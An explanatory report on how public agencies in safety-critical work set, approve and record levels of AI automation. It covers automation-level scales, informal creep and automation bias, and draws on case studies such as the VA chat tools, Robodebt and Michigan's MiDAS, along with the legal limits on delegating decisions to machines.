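# How public agencies in safety-critical work decide, approve and record how much to automate with AI

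## Automation levels and what an agency decides when it sets one

A safety-critical agency is a public body whose errors can directly kill or injure people, such as an air traffic authority, an ambulance service, a public hospital, a weather warning office or a nuclear regulator. These agencies automated parts of their work long before machine learning arrived. The chapter *Automation* (2003) in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human factors design standard defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human used to do, which includes both autopilots and neural networks. Newer tools have widened the range of tasks that a machine could take on, from reading scans to ranking emergency calls. For each task, someone has to set an automation level, which is how much of the task the machine does and what a person must do before the machine's output takes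 effect.

Saying that an agency "uses AI" doesn't specify how much it has automated. Suppose two ambulance services use the same AI software to score calls. In one, a dispatcher sees the score and may ignore it. In the other, the next free crew is sent automatically to the caller with the highest score. A wrong score can delay an ambulance in the second service without anyone having a chance to overrule it, whereas the dispatcher in the first can still do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) treats prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separately for a similar reason.

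### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It proposed ten levels for dividing the work between operator and computer. In the wording that later writers mostly use, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers the full set of options at level 2, a few of them at level 3, and just one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. From level 7 up, the computer acts first. It always reports to the person afterwards at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and reports only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 the person has no part in the process.

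Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was a reply to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, though its inventors had never meant it to do so.

A single scale of automation levels is awkward to use because most tasks are made up of several tasks. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages, each with its own level from low to high: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A flood-warning system could collect river readings and forecast the peak with no human involvement, suggest a warning, and leave a forecaster to issue it. Its levels for the four stages would be high, high, low and lowest, which a single number can't describe.

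The three also offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, a much more ambitious aim than the one from 1978. They warned that automation changes human work and does not merely replace it. For example, someone who used to rank calls and now checks a machine's ranking has a different job, and may do it less well.

### Five working levels

An official writing a permission needs fewer than ten levels, with clearer boundaries between them. Five are enough: the tool informs, recommends, acts after approval, acts unless stopped, or acts alone. The lowest level comes from the four-stage model, since a tool that informs gathers and analyses information but has no part in the choice. The other four come from the older ten-step ladder, divided where the person's role changes. The quickest way to tell the levels apart is to ask what happens if the person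 does nothing.

| Working level | On the ten-level scale | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | 1 for the choice itself | No choice, no action |
| Recommends | 2 to 4 | The advice sits on the screen |
| Acts after approval | 5 | The machine waits |
| Acts unless stopped | 6 | The machine acts when the time runs out |
| Acts alone | 7 to 10 | The machine has already acted |

This simplification loses some distinctions. A tool that shows one option influences its user more than a tool that shows ten, but both count as recommending. The top level includes both machines that report every action and machines that report none. Because the levels don't capture these differences, an agency should write them into the conditions of the approval.

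Five-step scales are also in current use elsewhere, though their steps do not always match. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate AI agents (software that plans and acts towards a goal) on a scale by Feng and colleagues that names the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the "approver" step, the agent consults the person only in specified risky situations, so this step allows much more autonomy than "acts after approval", where the machine asks every time. Liu and colleagues also treat autonomy as only one factor in risk, and they place an agent whose actions nobody can undo in their top risk tier however closely people supervise it.

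### A dispatch tool at each level

In this invented example, an ambulance service takes about 1,000 emergency calls a day. A call taker types what the caller reports, a dispatcher gives the call one of four urgency categories, and crews go out in order of urgency. The service has bought a tool that estimates how urgent each call is from the typed notes and a live transcript. The example concerns how much to automate the ranking of calls. Choosing which crew to send is a separate task that stays with the dispatcher throughout.

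If the tool informs, it marks phrases such as "not breathing" in the transcript and shows earlier calls from the same address, and the dispatcher decides the category. If it recommends, it also proposes a category, and the dispatcher types in that one or another. If it acts after approval, the proposed category is already filled in, and the dispatcher clicks once to queue the call under it. If it acts unless stopped, it queues the call under the proposed category after 20 seconds unless the dispatcher changes the category first. If it acts alone, it queues the call immediately, and staff review the ranking afterwards, if at all.

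The middle three levels look almost the same on the screen. Adding a pre-filled field changes "recommends" to "acts after approval", and adding a timer changes that to "acts unless stopped". A supplier could make either change in a settings menu.

A lower level of automation does not always protect callers better. If the invented tool correctly identifies a cardiac arrest while every dispatcher is on another line, the call moves up automatically at "acts unless stopped", whereas at "acts after approval" it waits until a dispatcher is free to click. When the tool wrongly moves a call up, the harm is harder to see, because other calls move down and a dispatcher who approves one category at a time may never look at them.

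### The scales of two safety regulators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly based its scale on the four-stage model. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) sorts systems by how much authority the end user keeps, where authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. At Level 1A, the system adds to what the user perceives. At 1B, it helps the user choose, for example by suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot can accept or amend. At 2A, it can also decide and act, but the user can override everything, as a pilot can break off an automatic landing. EASA's example for 2B is a virtual co-pilot that makes some decisions itself and adjusts the division of tasks during the flight. At 3A, the user, such as one operator monitoring a fleet of drones, can override the system only when safety requires it, typically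 after an alert, and at 3B there is no user.

EASA tells applicants who are unsure between two levels to assume the higher one, and it gives a system with several functions the highest level that any of them reaches. The level stays the same when the crew switches a function off. This makes sense because EASA uses the level, together with the harm a failure could do, to decide how much evidence to ask of an applicant. EASA also said that it would at first accept no supervised-learning components (which learn from labelled examples) in the most critical classes of software, where a failure could do the most harm.

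Issue 02 gave guidance only up to Level 2. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. A September paper by EASA (2026) for Asia-Pacific aviation directors still lists it as proposed. That paper also describes four broad levels, including a Level 0 that is not in Issue 02. Level 0 covers AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting with a user or feeding a decision. According to a personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), Proposed Issue 03 also introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring in place of a human. Rulemaking is behind the guidance. The first formal proposal, from November 2025, addresses Levels 1 and 2, as Aviación al Día reported in *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*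 (2025).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects plants that other organisations run, and it drew up its automation levels to prepare for applications it expected to receive. The levels in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, from May 2023, run from 0, no AI, to 4, a machine that operates and controls with no human intervention. Level 1 covers guidance and optimisation that would not affect plant safety, security or control. At Level 2 the algorithm recommends, and a person vets the recommendation and carries it out. At Level 3 the machine decides and acts under human oversight. Because Levels 1 and 2 differ largely in the possible consequences of an error, the NRC's scale combines who acts with what could go wrong, which EASA measures separately.

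| Working level | EASA, Issue 02 | NRC, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | 1A | 1, with no effect on plant safety |
| Recommends | 1B | 2, with a possible effect on plant safety |
| Acts after approval | 2A | No exact match |
| Acts unless stopped | 2A or 2B | 3 |
| Acts alone | 3A or 3B | 4 (3A is closer to 3) |

The NRC called its levels notional and said only that higher ones may require greater scrutiny. It also distinguished automation from autonomy. A reactor protection system that shuts the reactor down when a reading crosses a fixed limit is automation, because people wrote the rule in advance. In an autonomous system, both the trigger and the response come from training on data. The protection system ranks high on the working levels because it acts alone, yet few engineers would want to require a person to approve each shutdown. A high level is therefore not proof of recklessness,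 and how well people can predict what the system will do matters at least as much as its level.

The 2023 table appears to be the NRC's latest. The NRC's overview, which was updated on 5 November 2026 and mostly calls AI "super intelligence", contains no new scale. It does describe a review, published in October 2024, that covered NRC regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI.

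### Objections to levels

Some leading experts on automation think levels are a mistake. The bluntest official criticism comes from the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The board thought the armed forces used too little autonomy, but after reviewing many Pentagon-funded studies of levels, it called such schemes "counter-productive". It argued that levels draw attention to the computer rather than to the collaboration between the computer and its operator, and wrongly suggest that a vehicle can work at one level for a whole mission. The board wanted designers to allocate each function explicitly to the human or the computer, and to let the allocation vary with the phase of the mission and the level of command.

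*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) questioned whether the level of automation predicts people's performance, workload and understanding of the situation, as researchers had long hoped. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments seemed to show that it did, but only four of the 18 used participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning examined those four and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scope simulator. They looked at the rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance on the routine main task, where 1 means that more automation went with better performance and −1 that it went with worse. The correlation was 1 in one experiment, about −0.8 in another and 0 in the other three.

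Given the results of these five experiments, an agency has no grounds for predicting from an automation level alone how its controllers or dispatchers will cope. Each experiment compared only a few conditions, so together they cannot rule out a pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that the predictions may hold for simple work.

They also report that several airlines at first defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy, then dropped those policies. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system independently, in many combinations that cannot be ranked from low to high. They add that when a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, nobody said yes.

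David Kaber had defended levels of automation as handy and as the best thing the field could offer designers until something better came along. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts poorly is not very handy, and their argument on this point is stronger than Kaber's. They also argued that waiting for a replacement makes it harder to find one.

An agency can also use a level as a permission. When it approves a tool to "recommend", it limits the tool's authority but does not predict how well staff will perform under that limit, so it has to test that on its own staff. The airlines' trouble came from using one hierarchy for a whole cockpit, and the remedy is to set a level for each task. In the invented dispatch service, the level can be "acts alone" for transcribing the call and "recommends" for ranking it, with no automation for sending the crew. Conditions can then serve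 the purpose the Defense Science Board had for its allocation by phase. For example, the tool recommends on ordinary calls and drops to "informs" when the line is bad or the caller speaks a language in which nobody has tested it.

Jamieson and Skraaning warned that adding more scales and tying them to circumstances would end in describing each situation separately, with no general prediction left. That is a serious loss for a scientific theory, but an approval ought to describe a single situation.

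EASA advises applicants against dividing a system into fine-grained functions, because a low-level function that no user was ever going to supervise can then raise the classification of the whole system. In a dispatch service, staff also cannot remember forty separate permissions, so it is sensible to set a level for each task that a dispatcher would recognise as a single task.

Even when an agency sets a level for each task, with conditions, the setting does not specify the quality of human review, meaning a person's check of the machine's output in an individual case. At the level "acts after approval", one dispatcher may have the full transcript and half a minute to approve a ranking, while another has a coloured box and two seconds. EASA likewise says that in aviation, putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the authority should ask whether the expected human role is realistic.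 The conditions should therefore also cover the time and information reviewers get.

### Formal decisions, creep and automation bias

In a formal automation decision, a named official sets the automation level for a stated task and its conditions, and gives the date and reasons. In the invented service, the director of operations might decide that from 1 March the tool will recommend urgency categories for calls in English and only provide information on all others, and that dispatchers will see the transcript beside every recommendation. The director would cite the results of a three-month trial as the reasons. This decision sets the approved level. The level in practice is the one at which staff and software actually work, and it can come to differ from the approved level without anyone intending it.

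Informal creep is a rise in the automation level actually in use that no one with authority decided or recorded. A software update, a staff shortage or habit can cause it. The higher level may serve callers better, but nobody assessed it beforehand, and after a death nobody can say who allowed it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used the name "misuse" for the wider problem of people relying too much on automation, and then failing to monitor it or making biased decisions. Workload and the machine's reliability both affect how well people monitor it, so dispatchers in a busy control room are at risk of monitoring a usually correct tool poorly. Automation bias in individuals can lead to creep in the organisation. If the invented tool is approved to act after a dispatcher's click, and dispatchers come to click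 within a second on every call, the tool is practically acting alone, even though its approved level is still "acts after approval".

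## How automation rises without a decision

The invented ambulance service can rise above its approved level of automation without a purchase, a software change or a meeting. Most approval processes start when somebody proposes something, so they miss informal creep, which needs no proposal. Informal creep can happen in at least six ways, and several can occur in the same agency at once.

| Route | What changes | Who could notice | Why nobody seeks approval |
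|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept nearly everything | How carefully people check | The reviewers, or anyone who studies the logs | The software and the written procedure stay the same |
| Caseloads grow or the agency cuts staff | The time available for each check | Front-line staff and supervisors | Managers treat it as a staffing matter |
| A default switches from "ask" to "proceed" | One setting | Whoever switches it | The agency already owns the tool |
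| Staff bring in general chat tools | The task | The user, but rarely a later reader | The agency has cleared the tool for office work |
| A pilot never ends | How long the tool runs and how many people it affects | The project team | The team already has a permission |
| A tool moves to a more serious task | The harm an error can do | Staff who know both tasks | The calculation looks familiar |

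Engineers can also add to a system's authority through successive design changes, as Boeing's did on the 737 MAX.

### Habit and workload

Habitual approval is hard to detect, because people approve nearly everything both when they have stopped checking and when the tool is nearly always right. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a security newsletter article, reports that users approve 93% of AI agents' permission requests. Careful reviewers would also approve 93% if that share of the requests were harmless. To tell the two cases apart, an agency needs the catch rate, the share of a tool's errors that human reviewers notice and correct. It can't get this from an approval log, because the log doesn't mark which approvals were mistakes.

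The reviewers may not notice the change either. In the invented service, a dispatcher might read the transcript before every click in March, only for odd-looking calls in June, and hardly ever by September, without having decided to stop.

Workload can have the same effect on dispatchers who remain conscientious. Suppose the invented service approved its tool to act after a dispatcher's click, assuming that each check would take 30 seconds. At 1,000 calls a day, checking takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. Two years later the service gets 1,200 calls a day and, after staff cuts, has five hours a day for checking. That leaves 15 seconds a call, half the review time the approval relied on, although the finance committee voted only on the number of posts and never discussed the tool.

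Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), made the argument from workload openly at a Washington conference in October 2026. He said a human in the loop was "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore", and he wanted the tools to "do the work, and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). That arrangement is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale and "acts alone" on the five working levels.

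Rojas did attach conditions, starting with minimal privileges and a minimal role for agents. They would run without a person only where an agency had a very good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and kept a "demilitarized zone", a buffer network between its internal systems and the outside. The agency would also monitor its networks and tools continuously. He also called for regulation, citing railways and nuclear energy as good precedents. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop. He compared the situation to giving a gun to a child, where "you are still responsible for the consequences".

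Few cases of creep come with conditions as explicit as these. But the conditions mostly limit what an agent can reach and damage, which makes sense for IT security. They would do little for an ambulance caller whom a tool had ranked too low, because that harm comes from the tool doing its permitted job badly. Rojas was also giving an opinion at a conference, not setting a level of automation for a stated task, and his remarks don't show that his department has already removed its reviewers.

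An agency's approval to automate a task may depend on staff it no longer has. The agency can then hire reviewers, narrow the task, or openly raise the approved level of automation and explain why. If it does none of these, the level of automation in practice rises without a decision.

### Settings and chat tools

Changing a default can take one click. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reported that the share passes 40% by the time users have run 750 sessions, and that experienced users also interrupt the agent more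 often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

The two trends are compatible because a user who approves every action can simply refuse a bad one, while a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. In terms of the working levels, many of these users have moved from "acts after approval" to "acts unless stopped". Anthropic interpreted the change as a gradual build-up of trust, and added that part of it may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences.

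These figures count sessions and turns, not errors, so we can't tell from them whether users interrupt at the moments that matter. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up early. And a programmer who switches off the prompts mostly risks their own project. If a shift supervisor did the same in the invented control room, one click would change how the service ranks emergency calls for a whole city, and the director of operations might never see the setting.

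Chat tools enter safety-critical work differently, because the agency has often already approved them for something else. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, gave staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and authorised both for use with patient information. In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, issued an early warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It pointed out that clinicians could copy the tools' output into health records and use it to support medical decisions. Two officials were driving the work on AI in health care through an "informal collaboration", and the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks.

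The VA Office of Inspector General published its full findings in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another through an internal application and classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. The department could not measure how widely staff used the tools in patient care, and one of its AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

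VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. It classed the scribe as high-impact AI, the US federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The label required testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and extra human oversight. A clinician could get much the same kind of note by giving a transcript to a chat tool, which had none of these safeguards. The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool composes new text. That objection seems right, but the more basic mistake was to classify the product without examining the task.

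Nobody knows how much harm followed, if any. The inspectors cited a study that found a hallucination rate (the rate of false or invented content) of 1.5% in AI-written clinical documentation. The researchers judged 44% of those hallucinations major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Those figures don't describe VA's own tools. The inspectors also looked for mentions of AI in the health service's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found none. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and the department had no way to tell afterwards which notes AI had drafted.

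VA leaders told the inspectors that they had deliberately put quick access to the tools ahead of safeguards they thought impractical, and one cited guidance to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspector general accepted that this view was consistent with White House policy on removing bureaucratic obstacles. The department had decided to distribute the tools, but not which clinical tasks they could perform. It now plans to decide that by April 2027, about eighteen months after the review began.

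The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. In one paragraph of an appendix, they named the task, said they had checked the output against the original material, took responsibility for the result and explained why the use did not count as high-impact.

### Robodebt

In the invented service, the three-month pilot might be due to end on 31 May but continue because the licence runs until December and the dispatchers like the tool. A shift manager might then start using its urgency scores to pick out callers who will get a nurse's phone call instead of an ambulance. The software wouldn't have changed, but a wrong score could now mean that no ambulance comes.

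Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme began as a pilot that grew, and it gave a familiar tool a more serious role. Neither the Department of Human Services, which ran it, nor the Michigan unemployment agency in the next case is a safety-critical agency. Their errors took money from people, often with terrible consequences, but did not directly kill or injure them. Both cases are useful because official investigators later reconstructed who had decided what.

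Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 (Australian Public Service Commission, *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*) and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). For years before that, the department had compared welfare records with tax records, and compliance officers had investigated the mismatches. There was "human intervention in every investigation", according to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The Ombudsman added that the new scheme used the same calculation but a different kind of information.

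For its new input, the system took a person's annual employment income from the tax office and averaged it over 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. Their annual income is $13,000, or an average of $500 a fortnight, so the system calculates $500 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The department demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise.

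On the working levels, the data match went from "informs" to something like "acts unless stopped", except that the person accused had to stop it. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, but at its height the scheme sent out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

Robodebt was formally approved. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people referred to it by an earlier royal commission, records that the department sent its proposal to the Minister for Social Services on 12 February 2015 and that he authorised further work on 20 February. On 25 March, the Cabinet committee that controls spending approved it as a budget measure, from a portfolio that had put forward 51 proposals.

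The committee did not decide that averaged income could be the basis for a debt. The royal commission found that the submission did not mention averaging or the Department of Social Services' advice that this use of it was unlawful. Ministers approved the scheme without learning about averaging, the step that did the damage. The scheme began as a pilot and, according to Services Australia, which now runs these payments, went through several versions under different names.

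The Ombudsman's later inquiry also failed as a check. The department paused the system in January 2017 after public criticism, and in April the Ombudsman concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry, and that another, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It cleared the other four people of corruption, and it referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence. Averaging continued until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it did not comply with the law.

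In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". An officer who asked for payslips would have prevented many false debts, but one who had to apply the same average would have prevented very few, as Michigan had already found out.

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency on 1 October 2013. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The system compared the quarterly wages employers reported with the weeks a person had claimed benefits. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, MiDAS spread it evenly over the 13 weeks, so any week of benefits in that quarter looked like a week with earnings. It then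 sent the claimant a questionnaire.

The agency treated claimants as having committed fraud if they did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It also did so if they said they had felt entitled to benefits because "I needed the money", even if they had just denied providing false information on purpose. Fraud requires intent under Michigan law, and the MiDAS software could not establish it. MiDAS usually made its determinations at night. Notices then went out automatically, with penalties of two to four times the overpayment, and the agency could then seize tax refunds and part of a person's wages.

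Most of this automation was intended. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible. The specification allowed three settings for each type of issue: the system could decide it, lead staff through it or leave it to them. The agency had sole control of the "logic trees", the if-then rules that led to a finding of fraud. According to another ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had advised a lower level of automation, at which the system would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it.

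Even CSG's version would have encouraged examiners to agree with the system. They would have had to send a case to a manager for approval only if they disagreed with it, and an agency that designs human review this way builds in automation bias. CSG also wanted to reverse an agency culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive.

It is less clear that anyone with authority had decided whether a machine could lawfully find intent. A later ruling in the case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (FindLaw), describes the roles of individual officials. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". He had not reviewed whether spreading income over a quarter was legal. Sharon Moffet-Massey became director in April 2014, when the system was already largely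 in place. She had the final say on changes to it, and her name appeared under "authorized by" on the fraud notices.

In September 2015 the US Department of Labor said that an automated system may not make a fraud determination. The agency using the system answered that its staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. It had switched the system on almost two years earlier, evidently without first getting a clear answer from the department.

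The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its fraud findings, and the results allow a rough comparison of cases with and without staff involvement. The agency reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it had reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had resolved and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator. In most of the reversals, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

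Investigators may have prevented some false findings, or they may have received stronger cases. Either way, 44% is a very poor result for human review. An interim release, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), partly explains it. Of the reversed cases that staff had some part in, 72% involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter. Staff who made determinations used the same logic trees as the software, and those trees required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant had not answered. A decision recorded under a person's name may therefore have involved no more judgement than one the system had marked "batch", its label for automatic steps.

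The case also involves informal creep. Under the formal setting, staff might make the decisions, but the rules they had to follow left them nothing to decide. The agency's own figures also differ on how much the machine did. One estimate that the court cited was that about 14.8% of the determinations potentially came from automatic adjudication. According to the final review, the computer resolved 40,195 of 62,784 cases, or 64%. The two figures probably use different definitions, but the agency would not have had to estimate if it had recorded the level of automation for each case.

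Moffet-Massey had the automatic decisions switched off in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state moved her to other work in January 2017. Years of litigation left the question of personal responsibility largely unresolved. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sutton (2023) ruled for Moffet-Massey and Geskey on appeal because the four remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reported that a separate case ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

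### Creep as learning from experience

A defender of creep could reply that welfare fraud systems are a poor comparison and that much of creep is just people learning. Staff who use a tool every day know its strengths better than a committee does and give it more freedom as it proves reliable, while an approval can be out of date within a year. Anthropic's figures support some of this, since users gave the agent more freedom gradually and kept interrupting it. The company also concluded that the models can handle more freedom than people currently give them. If that is also true in public agencies, a strict rule against creep could keep useful tools at too low a level of automation for years.

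This defence works where people soon find out they were wrong. A programmer often does, because the program breaks. A dispatcher who approves a bad ranking may never hear what happened to the caller it pushed down the queue. In Michigan, many claimants learned of the findings against them only after the deadline for appeal had passed, so the appeals that could have exposed the errors came late or not at all. Staff there did learn from experience, which led the agency to lower the level of automation, but it took 22 months.

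Personal experience is also a poor guide to rare errors. Suppose the hypothetical tool gets one ranking in a hundred wrong, at random. A dispatcher who watches it rank 100 calls has a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.99^100), and could reasonably come to trust it. Across 1,000 calls a day, the tool would make about ten mistakes. The service could discover this by pooling all its dispatchers' records and following up on what happened to the callers, but when automation creeps up without a decision, nobody makes that assessment.

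The invented service may save lives once its dispatchers stop reading transcripts, because ambulances leave sooner. But nobody has compared the callers who gained with those who lost, or agreed to answer for the result. After a death, the director can say that the approval required a dispatcher to check, and the dispatcher can reply that 15 seconds is too short to check a call properly.

If six months of use really have shown that a tool should have more authority, the director has good evidence for a formal decision to grant it. But formal decisions take time. VA has given itself until April 2027 to define the permitted clinical uses of tools that its staff were already using in 2025. Few clinicians will wait that long for a tool that saves them an hour of typing, so an agency that wants its staff to ask first has to answer them quickly.

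## What the law lets an agency hand to a machine

Before an agency looks at trial results, it has to check that it has the legal power to automate the step. Michigan's unemployment agency evidently began automating fraud findings without settling this. A successful trial doesn't give an agency that power, and a court may later undo decisions made without it.

### Powers that belong to people

Legislatures usually give a power to the holder of an office, such as a minister or commissioner. The holder may not simply pass it on, because the legislature chose who should use the power and answer for it. In the UK, only the minister or the department's own employees may use a minister's power, unless the legislation expressly or implicitly lets someone else do so (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, 2024).

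Lawful delegation can involve several people. Australia's parliament gave the Commissioner of Taxation the power to cancel interest on late tax. One person could not handle all the requests, so the Commissioner delegated the power to a Deputy Commissioner, and an officer in Hobart had authority to use it in the deputy's name. A computer isn't an officer, so it can't be authorized in this way unless a statute provides for it.

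An official can use a tool without handing over a legal power. For example, an officer who works out interest on a calculator still decides whether to cancel the interest. Of the five working levels, "informs" and "recommends" therefore seldom raise a formal legal problem. "Acts after approval" leaves the power with the official only if the official makes a real decision when approving. At "acts unless stopped" and "acts alone", an agency generally needs legal authority for the machine to act if the law gives the decision to a person.

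Many tasks don't depend on a power of this kind. The statute governing the invented ambulance service might require the service as a whole to answer emergency calls, without naming anyone who must rank them. The director would then have more freedom over the ranking than a tax commissioner has over interest. The service's lawyer should read the wording of the statute before looking at the tool.

### Germany and Sweden

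Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an "administrative act" (roughly, a binding official decision in an individual case) to be fully automated only if a legal provision permits the automation and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it may choose between lawful outcomes, and a margin of assessment when the courts defer to its judgement on whether a legal term fits the facts. If a law allowed the automation, a machine could grant a parking permit that every resident of a street is entitled to, but not one that the authority may refuse at its discretion.

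This rule takes the choice away from the agency that would save money by automating. It also protects people with unusual cases, since a legislature normally grants discretion so that somebody will look at such cases. But an agency can't automate a discretionary decision even when the outcome is nearly always the same. Parliament can still make exceptions by statute, and it has set different conditions for taxes and social benefits.

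The weak point of section 35a is that it covers only fully automated acts. An act arguably falls outside it if a clerk approves whatever appears on the screen.

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act is much more permissive. Under section 28, in force since July 2018, one official may make a decision, several may make it together, or the authority may make it automatically. The section doesn't exclude discretion or list suitable tasks. It settles whether a machine's output can count as a decision and leaves each agency to work out where automation is sensible. (Finland has a more detailed statute.)

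Because the permission is so broad, much depends on supervision afterwards. Researchers working for the Nordic Council of Ministers found that courts in the Nordic and Baltic countries played little part in controlling digital administration, and that the Nordic ombudsmen seemed to have taken the lead. An ombudsman can get a tax system corrected after complaints, but a later correction is little help to someone whose ambulance came too late.

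### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies in both countries. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

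The leading case on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

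The court found that the score met each condition in Article 22. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The score was plainly the product of automated processing. The court also found that it affected her significantly, relying on the referring German court's finding that the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Since the bank drew "strongly" on the score, producing it was itself a decision under Article 22.

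The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank would be unable to, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

Many governments had treated Article 22 as a right that each person has to invoke, but the court called it a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone complains. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of permitted cases, which would be the same three exceptions.

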